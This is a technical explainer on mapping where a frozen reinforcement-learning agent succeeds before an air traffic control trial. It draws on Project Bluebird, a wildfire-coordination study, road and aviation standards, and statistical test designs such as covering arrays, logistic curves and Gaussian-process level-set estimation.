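# Mapping where a reinforcement-learning agent is competent before it enters a trial

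## What is an operational envelope, and why measure a learned agent's before a trial?

An operational envelope is the set of conditions in which tests show, at a stated confidence, that a system succeeds at least as often as its users require. A reader can guess part of the envelope of hand-written software from its code, because a programmer who writes a rule for crossing traffic knows which traffic the rule is for. In reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, a program learns its behaviour by trial and error, so there are no such rules to read. If the finished program copes with eight aircraft but fails with fourteen, no designer chose that limit, and testing is the way to find it.

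The problem now arises in UK air traffic control research. NATS, the company that runs the country's en route air navigation service, works with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter on Project Bluebird, which develops software agents that might one day advise controllers. NATS funds the project jointly with UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder. Bluebird's agents learn in a digital twin, a simulation built from and checked against data from one particular real system. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) identify that system as the London Area Control Centre's airspace between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, along with the fictional airspace in which NATS trains its recruits.

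### How the agent learns, and what it has learned

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a number, called the reward, which is higher the better things went. Training adjusts the agent to raise the total reward over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. The result is a policy, a function from states to actions.

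*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes one Bluebird agent. It is a case study on the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, an open-source tool for arguing that a system deserves trust. The agent's state holds the relative bearings and distances of aircraft, their vertical separations, the time since the last action and each aircraft's deviation from its planned route. Its actions are turns, climbs and descents. Its reward goes up when aircraft stay apart and keep to the centreline of their routes, and goes down when the agent issues too many instructions or keeps reversing them. The policy is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, which gives a probability for every available action. During training, the agent explores by choosing actions at random according to those probabilities.

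A second network learns the value function, an estimate of how much reward the agent will collect from the present state onwards. Training requires this estimate, and a sudden drop in it might also serve as a warning during a trial. But a low value only means that the network predicts less reward. Researchers would have to establish by experiment how that relates to a controller's idea of a safety margin.

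When training ends, the developers freeze the policy so that it no longer changes. An envelope describes one frozen policy, so if they retrain the agent, the old map no longer applies. It also no longer applies if they change the code around the network. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained policies to make small heading or level adjustments in short bursts, then added a wrapper that merges each burst into one instruction of the kind a controller would give. In their lateral navigation experiments, a policy with five actions plus the wrapper performed comparably to one trained with 37 actions. Two agents with identical networks but different wrappers would issue different instructions, so a tester has to freeze the wrapper as well as the network.

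### The definition

The frozen policy succeeds with probability p(x) under run conditions x. This probability accounts for variation in everything x does not specify, such as how quickly pilots respond. For a required success rate p\*, the true envelope is the set of all x for which p(x) ≥ p\*, and its boundary is the line where p(x) falls to p\*.

Nobody can observe p(x) directly, so a tester runs the agent many times at or near x, counts the successes, and calculates a lower confidence bound L(x). If the whole test were repeated many times, L(x) would be no higher than the true p(x) in, say, at least 95% of the repetitions. The measured envelope is the set of x for which L(x) ≥ p\*. Conditions can fall outside it either because the agent fails there too often or because nobody has tested there enough. An agent that fails one run in ten still has about a 12% chance of completing twenty runs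 without a failure, so twenty clean runs are weak evidence that an agent meets a required success rate of 99%.

Take an invented example in which an agent keeps aircraft apart in a single en route sector. Its testers vary four conditions: the number of aircraft in the sector (2 to 16), the angle at which a conflicting pair's tracks cross (0 to 180 degrees), the difference between the pair's speeds (0 to 150 knots) and the wind (0 to 120 knots). A run lasts thirty minutes and counts as a success if every pair stays at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, the real separation minimum that NATS teaches on its first course for trainee controllers. The required success rate is 99%, at 95% confidence.

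Even this toy case shows why an envelope is rarely a list of separate limits. Two aircraft flying head-on at about 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute. On the same track, with one 30 knots faster than the other, they close at half a nautical mile a minute. The 30-knot difference accounts for all of the closing speed on the same track but would change it little head-on. Similarly, the agent might cope with twelve aircraft in still air but only eight in an 80-knot wind. A sheet that listed "up to 12 aircraft, up to 80 knots" would then wrongly imply that the agent could handle twelve aircraft in that wind.

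The envelope also depends on what counts as success. Trainee controllers learn to issue instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. If the testers required this of the invented agent in addition to the minimum distances, its true envelope might shrink but could not grow.

### What the envelope is not

An aircraft's flight envelope is the combinations of speed, altitude and load that it can safely sustain. It describes only the airframe, so an agent can turn two aircraft towards each other while every aircraft in the sector stays within its flight envelope.

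The declared domain, known in standards as the operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. They can write it before running any tests. For the invented agent, it might be "this sector, at all hours, in any wind". If the measured envelope covers less than that, the developers can improve the agent, test more, or narrow the declared domain.

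The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations that the agent met while learning. A recent experiment shows that it is an unreliable guide to where the agent will do well or badly. It is still the most tempting substitute for an envelope, because the developers chose it and so already know it, and because it seems reasonable to expect an agent to do well on what it practised and badly on the rest.

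### An experiment with firefighting aircraft

In *Brittle by Design?*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) trained agents to coordinate ten firefighting aircraft (five seaplanes and five electric vertical take-off craft) in a wildfire simulation from the German Aerospace Center. Every ten simulated minutes, the coordinator assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting urban areas or building a suppression line. A run ends when the aircraft contain the fire, when the fire escapes the ten-by-ten-kilometre region, or after 24 hours. The two scenarios are a reproduction of the January 2025 Palisades fire in California and a hypothetical fire near a small town in the Pyrenees. In both, the fire starts at a random point within a four-square-kilometre zone.

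The researchers trained one coordinator only in Palisades and another only in the Pyrenees, for 150,000 runs each. They then froze both policies and tested them on the same 1,000 fires in each scenario, along with two untrained baselines. One baseline chose tactics at random, and the other followed a fixed rule that sends the electric aircraft to protect water sources and the seaplanes to protect urban areas. The table gives the percentage of fires that did not escape the region.

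| Policy | Palisades | Pyrenees |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Palisades | 98.1 | 6.2 |
| Trained in the Pyrenees | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| Fixed rule | 87.4 | 7.5 |
| Random tactics | 87.9 | 5.5 |

The Palisades coordinator looks excellent in the Palisades. In the Pyrenees, with the same fleet and choice of tactics, it did about as well as picking tactics at random. It did significantly worse than the fixed rule on the study's overall damage score.

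The fall from 98.1% to 6.2% overstates the loss, because the fleet is too small for the Pyrenees scenario and most fires escape there whatever anyone does. A fairer comparison is with a coordinator of the same design trained there, which reached 15.5%, so the Palisades coordinator achieved 40% of that result. The small fleet doesn't fully explain the failure, however, because the Palisades coordinator also did badly in a third scenario of moderate difficulty, the Aegean island of Salamis, which neither coordinator had seen. On Çetinkaya and colleagues' damage score, which runs from −1 to 1, it averaged 0.381 there, worse than random tactics (0.420) and the fixed rule (0.588).

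The Pyrenees coordinator contained 15.5% of the fires in the Pyrenees, where it trained, and 95.5% in Palisades, which it had never encountered. If a fire service required 90% containment, the coordinator's envelope would include Palisades and exclude the Pyrenees. It did slightly worse in Palisades than the Palisades specialist. The researchers call this shortfall insignificant in one passage, but the paired comparison gives p = 0.0012, so it is probably real, if small. They suggest that an easy scenario puts little pressure on an agent to learn good tactics, since almost anything works. That is plausible, but with so few scenarios it remains a conjecture.

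Differences within a single scenario also affected performance. When the researchers retrained the Pyrenees coordinator on fires that always began at the same point, it averaged 0.927 on that fire and −0.069 when the starting point varied within the original zone. A tester who treated the Pyrenees as a single condition and tested only at that point would have greatly overestimated where the coordinator was competent.

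A coordinator trained on both scenarios at once, within the same budget of runs, matched each specialist in the scenario that specialist had trained on, and scored highest of all in Salamis, at 0.824. But in a hotter, drier and windier version of Palisades, its average dropped from 0.973 to 0.380. Even though broader training had improved the agent, its developers still had to run the tests to learn how far its performance would fall in bad weather.

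The exact numbers warrant caution. The simulation assumes perfect information and aircraft that always follow their assigned tactics. The study also compares only one trained coordinator per regime, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs. The state includes a label for the scenario, so each specialist received an unfamiliar input when it was tested in another scenario. That could account for part of the Palisades coordinator's collapse, although the Pyrenees coordinator had the same disadvantage and lost little performance.

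### The proposal for air traffic control

Users of the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance method build an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a top-level claim to the evidence for it. In the air traffic control case study, the claim is that controllers, engineers and regulators can each understand the agent's behaviour well enough for their own purposes. Four suggested strategies, or strands of argument, support this claim. The third is to "characterise in advance where the agent behaves competently and where it does not", and then to monitor during the trial whether the agent is still in the region where it is competent.

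The case study names three tools for mapping an agent's competence before a trial. The first is the curriculum of Machine Basic Training, an assessment that adapts NATS's first course for trainee controllers to software agents. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the course's scenarios as a controlled benchmark for finding an agent's strengths, weaknesses and failure modes. The second is a set of structured probe scenarios, which test one condition or a chosen combination of conditions. The third is comparison with rules-based agents, which follow hand-written rules. Such a comparison helps with results like those in the firefighting study, where a containment rate of 6.2% is hard to interpret without knowing that a simple fixed rule achieves 7.5% on the same fires. The case study describes this method in a single sentence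 and doesn't specify a required success rate, a number of runs, or what to do when the three tools give conflicting results.

It is also inconsistent about how far the agent has got. In the overview, the agent has already completed its qualification under Machine Basic Training, but a later discussion question is whether it should go through the assessment, as rules-based and optimisation-based agents have. The published record fits the question better. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report assessments of one rules-based and one optimisation-based agent, neither of which passed overall, and say that further agents will follow when mature. The reinforcement-learning agent's qualification is therefore best read as part of the scenario, like the trial.

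The trial is hypothetical. The case study describes it as a "plausible near-future scenario" and the agent as part of simulation-based research. In the scenario, the agent watches live traffic in one London sector and recommends instructions to a controller, who may accept, change or override them. Only the controller speaks to pilots.

That would be an advisory trial. In a shadow trial, the agent makes decisions from live data, but nobody carries them out. Under full control, its instructions go to the aircraft. The same software can fall at different points on this scale. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between teaming with humans and advanced automation, because the agents can select and implement actions themselves. The case study places its advisory trial lower, between assisting humans and collaborating with them.

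Bluebird plans to start with a shadow trial. Karp and Iannotta, writing in *Aerospace America* before Easter 2025, described an experiment for 2026 in which an agent would receive real flight data over a one-way link and send its instructions to digital aircraft in the twin. Researchers would then compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still listed the live data feed as under development, and NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) reports no live trial.

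The harm from an unmapped weakness depends on the kind of trial. In a shadow trial, it produces a bad result on paper. In an advisory trial, safety depends on the controller noticing a poor recommendation within seconds, and the case study points out that people supervising good automation tend to drift into passive monitoring. *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), written for Stuff by a University of Warwick professor, quotes a controller who remembers the arrival of automated conflict alerts. The controller said that confidence came quickly, and that with it "you learn the small minority of situations where it isn't" right. Those controllers learned these situations on live traffic. If testers measure the envelope first, they can give the supervising controller a list of such situations on the first day.

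## Which conditions should the map cover?

That list can only contain situations that somebody thought to test. Before the first run, the testers must choose the axes of the map, which are the conditions they will vary from run to run. The testers of the invented agent chose four, including the number of aircraft and the wind, but the agent might perform poorly when pilots take twenty seconds to respond. If every simulated pilot responds immediately, the map won't show this weakness, however many runs the testers do.

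### Where the candidates come from

The first conditions to consider come from the task description. For automated road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a checklist that sorts conditions into scenery, which does not move; environmental conditions, such as weather, light and data connections; and dynamic elements, which are the other road users and the vehicle itself. These categories fit air traffic quite well. A sector's shape and routes are its scenery, wind and storms are its environment, and aircraft are its dynamic elements. Air traffic control also has coordinations, which are agreements about the level and point at which an aircraft passes to the next sector, and some are much harder to meet than others.

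Interviews with controllers add the situations that make ordinary traffic difficult. But controllers know what is hard for themselves, and may miss what is hard for an agent. In the firefighting study, a coordinator trained on a single starting point for the fire failed when that point moved within a small zone, a change that a fire officer might never have listed as a hazard.

Accident records contain combinations of conditions that few people would invent. In July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew had received an instruction to climb from its collision-avoidance system and an instruction to descend from the controller in Zurich. The controller was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance had taken his visual conflict alert out of service. A tester can take several candidate conditions for the map from this accident, including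 a pilot who receives contradictory instructions and a controller without the usual warnings.

Routine records help set realistic ranges. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, the Bluebird twin draws on more than 20 million flights since 2016, so a tester can find out how strong the wind gets and how often. But the records show traffic that controllers had already separated. Two aircraft that would have come dangerously close usually appear as having turned early and passed at a comfortable distance.

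Data faults are another source of conditions to map. The twin's aircraft positions combine several kinds of radar with signals that aircraft broadcast, and they arrive about every six seconds. An update could go missing, or two aircraft could swap labels. The agent's information can also be wrong without a fault, because agents in the twin receive a wind forecast while a different, hidden wind moves the aircraft. The map could therefore also cover the gap between the forecast and the hidden wind.

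The map should also cover the behaviour of other people. The twin's simulated pilots can respond late, and testers can make them misinterpret an instruction. The twin's developers also name lost communications, military activity and hijacking as sources of uncertainty in real operations, though they leave radio failures and airspace incursions to future work.

The agent's inputs can also suggest conditions to cover. One input to Bluebird's action-stacking agent is the turn that would point the first aircraft at the second, measured from −180 to 180 degrees. When the second aircraft is directly behind the first, a tiny sideways movement flips this number from one extreme to the other. This might be a special situation for a neural network, even though no controller would think of it as one.

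Some candidate conditions should not become axes of the map. Aircraft mass affects how fast an aircraft climbs, but controllers cannot see it, so they could not use a limit on mass. It is better to vary mass at random within the runs, so that the success rate reflects its effect. Testers can hold other conditions fixed if they record each fixed value as an assumption of the map.

### From words to numbers

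Testers turn a chosen condition into simulator runs by describing it in increasingly specific scenarios, a method that comes from automated driving. A functional scenario describes the condition in words, such as "two aircraft at the same level converge on crossing routes in a westerly wind". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, such as a crossing angle of 30 to 150 degrees, a wind of 0 to 120 knots and a pilot response time of 5 to 30 seconds. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value so that a simulator can run it. ISO also names an abstract scenario, which restates the functional scenario in a form that software can process.

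Turning words into ranges is easy to get wrong. For example, two aircraft each fly at 450 knots through the air, one heading east and the other tracking north, and both are 60 nautical miles from the point where their routes cross. In still air, they reach that point together after eight minutes. With an 80-knot wind from the west, the eastbound aircraft speeds up to 530 knots over the ground, while the northbound one slows to about 443 because it has to point partly into the wind. If nobody intervenes, they pass about 7.6 nautical miles apart, more than the required five.

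If a tester varies only the wind and keeps the same starting positions, the agent will seem to do very well in strong winds, because the wind has removed the conflict and left it nothing to do. To avoid this, the tester can include in the logical scenario the distance at which the aircraft would pass without any instructions. The tester then fixes that distance and calculates the starting positions that produce it in each wind.

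### What the standards require of a declared domain

Many of the ranges in a logical scenario come from the declared domain. Under ISO 34503, the developer of an automated vehicle must declare this domain in writing, with objective boundaries such as "wind up to 80 knots" rather than "strong wind".

ISO distinguishes the declared domain from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions where the vehicle will work. For the invented agent, the target domain is the London sector on every day of the year, including days with thunderstorms, whether or not the designers declared them. Where the target domain extends beyond the declared one, the developer needs ways to reduce the risk, such as a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its declared conditions. ISO concedes that no declared domain will list everything that can occur in the target domain.

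The standard also requires developers to use the declared domain as an input when they design scenarios, and to compare the finished set with the domain to see how much of it they have covered. ISO considers it important to test outside the declared domain as well, to guard against misuse. But the standard does not cover the basic procedures for testing each condition, so two developers could both comply with it and produce very different maps. ISO's catalogue still lists the first edition, from August 2023, as the published version.

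The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system should work, which is roughly what ISO calls the "operational design domain". EASA reserves "operational design domain" for the learned component inside the system. The component's domain restates the system's conditions in the finer detail that developers need to select training data and to monitor the component's inputs in service.

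The distinction is useful for Bluebird, even though NATS is regulated by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority and is not bound by EASA's documents. An operational domain for an air traffic agent might include "winds up to 80 knots". If the neural network has no input for wind, its operational design domain has to express that condition through the inputs it does have, such as each aircraft's distance from its route. A tester who checked only the range of each input might conclude that training had covered a windy day because every value was within its usual range, even if the values changed between updates in ways that training had not covered.

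EASA provides little help with this translation. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes passing conditions down to a system's machine-learning parts as less well understood than the equivalent step in conventional aviation development. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes EASA's guidance on the same point and proposes a table format for both domains. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, had already based such a format for aviation on the road standard ISO 34503.

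EASA's rules are still changing. Its March 2024 guidance did not cover reinforcement learning. On 3 June 2026, the agency published a proposed new issue for a ten-week consultation, and its announcement lists reinforcement learning among the additions. A separate proposal from November 2025 would create detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA hopes eventually to extend that framework to other parts of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving towards requirements for particular domains.

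EASA (2026) has suggested questions that aviation authorities could ask any developer, including where the boundaries of the intended domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Bluebird's testers could ask themselves the same questions before the rules are final.

### Too many combinations

The map quickly becomes too large to fill in as conditions are added. The testers of the invented agent might add four conditions to their original four: the share of aircraft that are climbing or descending, the mix of aircraft types, the pilots' response time and the rate of missed position updates. If they test each of the eight at five levels, they have 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations.

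Bluebird's twin runs at up to 200 times real speed, so a run that simulates thirty minutes takes at least nine seconds. Running every combination once would take a single simulation about 41 days. Running each one twenty times would take more than two years and still give only weak evidence for a success rate of 99%.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods testers ordinarily use to limit the number of tests. In equivalence partitioning, they divide the inputs into classes they expect to produce the same kind of behaviour and test one member of each. In boundary value analysis, they concentrate on the edges of those classes. Both methods work best when stable requirements define the classes, but with a learned policy the tester has to guess them. Richard and colleagues also warn that each step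 an agent takes affects the next, so two inputs in the same apparent class can lead to very different results. Their warning concerns agents with tools and memory. A frozen air traffic policy is much simpler, but an early turn still changes every situation that follows.

The third economy is combinatorial testing, which usually relies on a covering array. A pairwise covering array is a list of runs in which every level of each condition appears at least once with every level of each other condition. Three conditions with two levels each give eight combinations, but four runs are enough to cover all the pairs:

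| Run | Wind | Traffic | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Light | Prompt |
| 2 | Calm | Heavy | Slow |
| 3 | Strong | Light | Slow |
| 4 | Strong | Heavy | Prompt |

The test runs combine strong wind with heavy traffic, heavy traffic with slow pilots, and strong wind with slow pilots, but no run has all three. An agent that fails only when all three occur together would pass every test.

The saving is much larger for the eight-condition map. Eight conditions make 28 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 700 combinations to cover. Each run covers 28 of them, so at least 25 runs are necessary. A known array covers eight conditions at seven levels each in 49 runs. If the testers replace each condition's two surplus levels with any of the other five, the array still covers every combination they need. So 49 runs are enough, and search software can often find a shorter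 list.

Those 49 runs can contain at most 2,744 of the 7,000 three-way combinations of conditions, or 39%, and less than 8% of the four-way combinations. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 125 runs, and 343 are enough if testers use the same trick with a larger array.

An array can also miss failures in the pairs it covers. Software testers developed the method largely for programs that fail every time the wrong settings coincide, but a learned agent might fail in only one run out of ten with a particular pair of levels. In a 49-run array, each pair appears about twice on average, and such an agent has an 81% chance of getting through two runs without a failure. A weakness can also lie between levels. If the testers use 2, 5, 9, 12 and 16 aircraft, they will not see a problem that occurs only with 14.

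Some combinations are also impossible or pointless. For example, two aircraft on the same track at the same speed never get closer to each other, so they cannot produce a conflict. Richard and colleagues note that realistic constraints like this make compact arrays harder to construct.

Testers can use the same counting to measure the coverage of runs they have already done. Pairwise coverage is the share of the 700 pairs that appear in at least one run. One hundred runs with every level chosen at random would, on average, cover about 98% of the pairs and 55% of the three-way combinations. These percentages describe only the axes on the tester's list, so a set of tests can score 100% and include no wind if nobody made wind an axis.

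### The conditions behind Bluebird's published agent

The action-stacking study gives enough detail to work out what a published air traffic agent has and has not encountered. Carvell and colleagues trained separate policies for different tasks. Some policies steered two aircraft along their routes, two others did this while also keeping the aircraft apart, and another brought a single aircraft to its exit level. No policy used turns, climbs and descents together while keeping aircraft apart, which the researchers leave to future work.

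All the policies operated in the X-Plus sector, an artificial airspace that fits in a box 120 nautical miles across, with airways 20 nautical miles wide. Every aircraft was a Boeing 757-300. In the two-aircraft runs, both flew at 30,000 feet, and each started at a random point within four nautical miles of the beginning of a randomly chosen route. In the climb and descent runs, the starting and target levels were between 10,000 and 30,000 feet. The simulator updated every six seconds, as real UK radar does, and each run lasted thirty minutes.

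The researchers counted instructions in samples of 100 runs with two aircraft. For the policies that had to keep aircraft apart, they also recorded losses of separation, in which the aircraft came within five nautical miles of each other.

| Policy | Mean instructions per run | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, no penalty for frequent instructions | 113.0 | Not reported |
| Navigation, with penalty | 14.5 | Not reported |
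| Navigation, with penalty and stacking | 7.2 | Not reported |
| Navigation, 37 actions | 6.3 | Not reported |
| Navigation and avoidance, with stacking | 81.2 | 1 |
| Navigation and avoidance, 37 actions | 126.3 | 9 |

Together, the penalty and the stacking wrapper reduce the number of navigation instructions to what a controller might issue. The difference between 7.2 and 6.3 is small compared with the variation between runs. In the avoidance tests, the difference between one loss and nine is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of runs, but the tests compared only one trained policy of each kind.

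Even the better avoidance policy, the one with stacking, falls well short of the 99% standard in the invented example, because one loss in 100 runs puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at about 95%. It also issued far more instructions than the navigation policy. Carvell and colleagues illustrate it with a run in which the agent uses seven instructions to keep two aircraft, flying in opposite directions along the same routes, at least 18 nautical miles apart. The average was 81 instructions, or more than 40 per aircraft, whereas one of the study's criteria for a successful run was fewer than 30. If the researchers counted instructions in the same way for both, the typical avoidance run failed that criterion.

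The 100 test runs came from the same random process as the training runs. This is a reasonable way to compare two training methods, which was the purpose of the study, but it only measures the policy's average performance in the conditions where it was trained. Running 10,000 tests would make that average more precise but would still provide no information about other conditions.

A real London sector differs from those conditions in many ways.

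| Condition | Published agent | London airspace and its digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace | One artificial sector | 32 basic sectors, usually combined into 5 to 15 larger ones |
| Aircraft under control | One or two | As many as the traffic brings |
| Aircraft type | Boeing 757-300 | Many types, with varying mass and operating procedures |
| Altitude | 30,000 feet, or 10,000 to 30,000 for climbs and descents | 19,500 to 66,000 feet |
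| Wind | None among the listed parameters | Varies by place and height, and differs from the forecast |
| Pilots | No delays or errors among the listed parameters | Delays and misinterpreted instructions |
| Instructions | Turns, or changes of level | 11 kinds, including speed changes and deadlines for reaching a level |

Pairwise coverage measures the difference. On the eight-condition map, the avoidance tests varied the crossing angle and, on a generous count, covered all five of its levels. The other seven conditions stayed at one level each: two aircraft, one type, no climbs or descents, probably no difference in speed, and no listed wind, pilot delay or missed updates. The tests therefore covered 56 of the 700 pairs of levels, or 8%.

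Testers could explore much of the rest without retraining, by running the frozen avoidance policy with wind, slower pilots, missed updates or another type of aircraft. Wind looks like a good place to start. An 80-knot crosswind pushes an aircraft flying at 450 knots about ten degrees off its heading, which is as much as one of the agent's basic turns. The policy receives no information about wind, but it does receive each aircraft's distance from its route, so it might correct for the drift.

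The policy cannot run with a third aircraft because its input consists of exactly ten numbers, four for each of two aircraft and two for the pair. The developers could write code that passes the network data on two aircraft at a time, but the result would be a different agent that needs its own map.

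## How do planned probe scenarios locate the edge of competence?

With the axes chosen, the testers have to decide which points on the map to run. To see what different plans would find, suppose the table below gives the invented agent's true success rates, which real testers could never look up. The rates are percentages for one crossing angle and one speed difference.

| Aircraft | Still air | 40 knots | 80 knots | 120 knots |
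|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| 4 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 97.3 |
| 6 | 96.1 | 91.7 | 83.2 | 69.0 |
| 8 | 83.2 | 59.9 | 31.0 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 16.8 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

### Changing one condition at a time

The simplest plan starts from an easy baseline, such as two aircraft in still air, and changes one condition at a time. The testers raise the wind in steps to 120 knots, and the agent keeps succeeding in 99.8% of runs. Then they go back to still air and add aircraft. The agent succeeds in 96.1% of runs with six aircraft and 83.2% with eight. If the required success rate is 95%, the testers might conclude that the agent can handle up to six aircraft in winds of up to 120 knots.

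But these tests cover only the top row and the left-hand column of the table. With six aircraft in a 120-knot wind, the agent succeeds in just 69% of runs. Wind and traffic interact, so the effect of one depends on the level of the other. With two aircraft, there might be enough room to drift off course without harm, but with six, there is usually another aircraft nearby to drift towards.

The plan is still useful as a first step because it needs only 17 settings for the four original conditions at five levels each: the baseline, plus four changes to each condition. It also makes causes easy to identify. If success drops when only the wind changes, the wind is responsible. But the testers shouldn't remove a condition from the map just because it looked harmless at an easy baseline.

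### Grids and factorial designs

A factorial design runs every combination of the chosen levels. The smallest kind uses two levels per condition. For example, the testers could run the agent with two and eight aircraft, each in still air and in an 80-knot wind. The wind doesn't lower performance with two aircraft but lowers it by 52 percentage points with eight, and the difference between those two drops measures the interaction.

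A two-level design with all four conditions has 2⁴ = 16 settings, one fewer than the one-at-a-time plan. Each run also provides more information, because it helps estimate the effects of all four conditions. For example, half of the settings have strong wind and half have still air, so every run contributes to the estimate for wind. A covering array uses even fewer runs, usually too few to estimate how much a combination matters.

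Testing each condition at only two levels could miss a weakness between them. Five levels of each would cover the middle of the range but require 625 settings. At 200 runs per setting and nine seconds per run, completing the runs in sequence would take about 13 days, compared with eight and a half hours for the 17 settings of the one-at-a-time plan.

Most of that time would also go to settings where the result is almost certain, such as ten aircraft in a gale. Even a full grid only shows which two tested levels the boundary lies between. In the table, the limit for a 99% success rate in still air is between four and six aircraft.

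### Success curves

The testers can narrow this down by fitting a curve to the results. The usual choice is a logistic curve, in which the logarithm of the odds of success changes in a straight line. In still air, the invented agent follows

logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8 − 0.8n,

where n is the number of aircraft. Each additional aircraft multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.8, or about 0.45. Real testers would estimate the 8 and the 0.8 by finding the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. They could then set p to the required rate and solve for n.

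| Required success rate | Boundary | Most aircraft allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.3 | 6 |
| 99% | 4.3 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 1.4 | None of the tested numbers |

The same frozen policy can count as competent with up to ten aircraft, with up to four, or not at all, depending on the required success rate. A claim that the agent is competent with up to ten aircraft is therefore incomplete without that rate.

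The curve can also include wind. The whole table follows logit p = 8 − 0.8n − 0.005(n − 2)w, where n is the number of aircraft and w is the wind in knots. The last term is the interaction between the two, and it is zero when there are only two aircraft. At a required rate of 95%, the boundary moves from 6.3 aircraft in still air to 4.5 in a 120-knot wind. A testing team that fits this formula can draw the boundary as a line across the table, including at winds and traffic levels it never tested.

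This saving depends on the curve having the right shape, especially when the required success rate is high. Suppose testers run the agent in still air with 8, 10 and 12 aircraft and see success rates of 83.2%, 50% and 16.8%. A logistic curve passes through all three points, and so does a probit curve, which uses the cumulative normal distribution instead. But the 99% boundary falls at 4.3 aircraft on the logistic curve and 5.2 on the probit curve. The data can't settle whether the limit should be four aircraft or five, because no run had fewer than eight.

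Both curves also approach 100% as traffic gets lighter, regardless of how the agent performs. If a fault spoils 2% of the agent's runs at every level of traffic, no level meets a 99% requirement, but a curve fitted only to busy conditions would still show an envelope.

### Choosing each test from the results so far

The remedy is to run more tests near the boundary, but the testers don't know where it is until they have run some. They can use early results to choose later tests.

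Testers can reliably find the agent's limit by repeatedly halving the range only if the agent always succeeds below some number of aircraft and always fails above it. Four runs would then be enough to find the limit between 2 and 16 aircraft. When results vary from run to run, a single result can send the search the wrong way. For example, the invented agent has a 69% chance of succeeding in a single run with nine aircraft, and a success would send the search upwards, away from the 99% boundary at 4.3 aircraft.

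Adaptive sampling deals with this by fitting a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the agent's performance at points nobody has tested. It usually goes like this:

1. Run a small set of tests spread across the whole space.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results.
3. Find the point where the surrogate is least sure which side of the boundary it is on.
4. Run the agent there, add the result and refit.
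5. Stop when every point is clearly on one side, or when the budget runs out.

A common surrogate is a Gaussian process. It assumes that performance at nearby points is correlated, and a covariance function specifies how quickly the correlation fades with distance. At each untested point x, the Gaussian process predicts performance μ(x) with a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near previous tests and grows with distance from them.

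The task of finding all the points where an unknown function exceeds a threshold h is called level-set estimation. One simple way to choose the next test, known as the straddle rule, is to pick the point with the highest value of

1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − h|.

The first term is half the width of a 95% interval around the prediction, and the second is the prediction's distance from the threshold. A positive score means that the interval contains the threshold, so the point could be on either side. For the invented agent, a success rate of 99% corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. Partway through testing, the surrogate might give these predictions:

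| Candidate test | Predicted log-odds | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 aircraft, 20 knots | 6.3 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| 4 aircraft, still air | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 aircraft, 100 knots | 3.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The testers would run four aircraft in a 100-knot wind next. The surrogate's prediction for four aircraft in still air is closer to the threshold, but that prediction is already more certain.

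A more careful version of level-set estimation keeps an interval of plausible values for every candidate point and narrows it as results come in. The algorithm classifies a point as inside the envelope once its interval lies above the threshold, give or take a small tolerance ε, and as outside once the interval lies below. To choose the next test, it measures how far each unclassified point's interval extends above and below the threshold, takes the smaller of the two distances, and picks the point where that distance is largest. The algorithm is guaranteed to stop after a limited number of tests, and with a probability that the user chooses, any point it has misclassified has a true value within ε of the threshold.

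The proof assumes a finite list of candidate points and normally distributed noise with a known variance. It also assumes that the true surface is a sample from the Gaussian process, with exactly the covariance function that the algorithm uses. Agent tests may not meet these assumptions. A single run ends in success or failure, so its noise isn't normal, although testers can group runs or use a surrogate designed for yes-or-no results. The covariance function is a bigger problem because testers generally estimate it from the same few results they are trying to interpret. If it is wrong, the algorithm can place a point on the wrong side of the boundary with high confidence.

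### Scoring ships by their margin of safety

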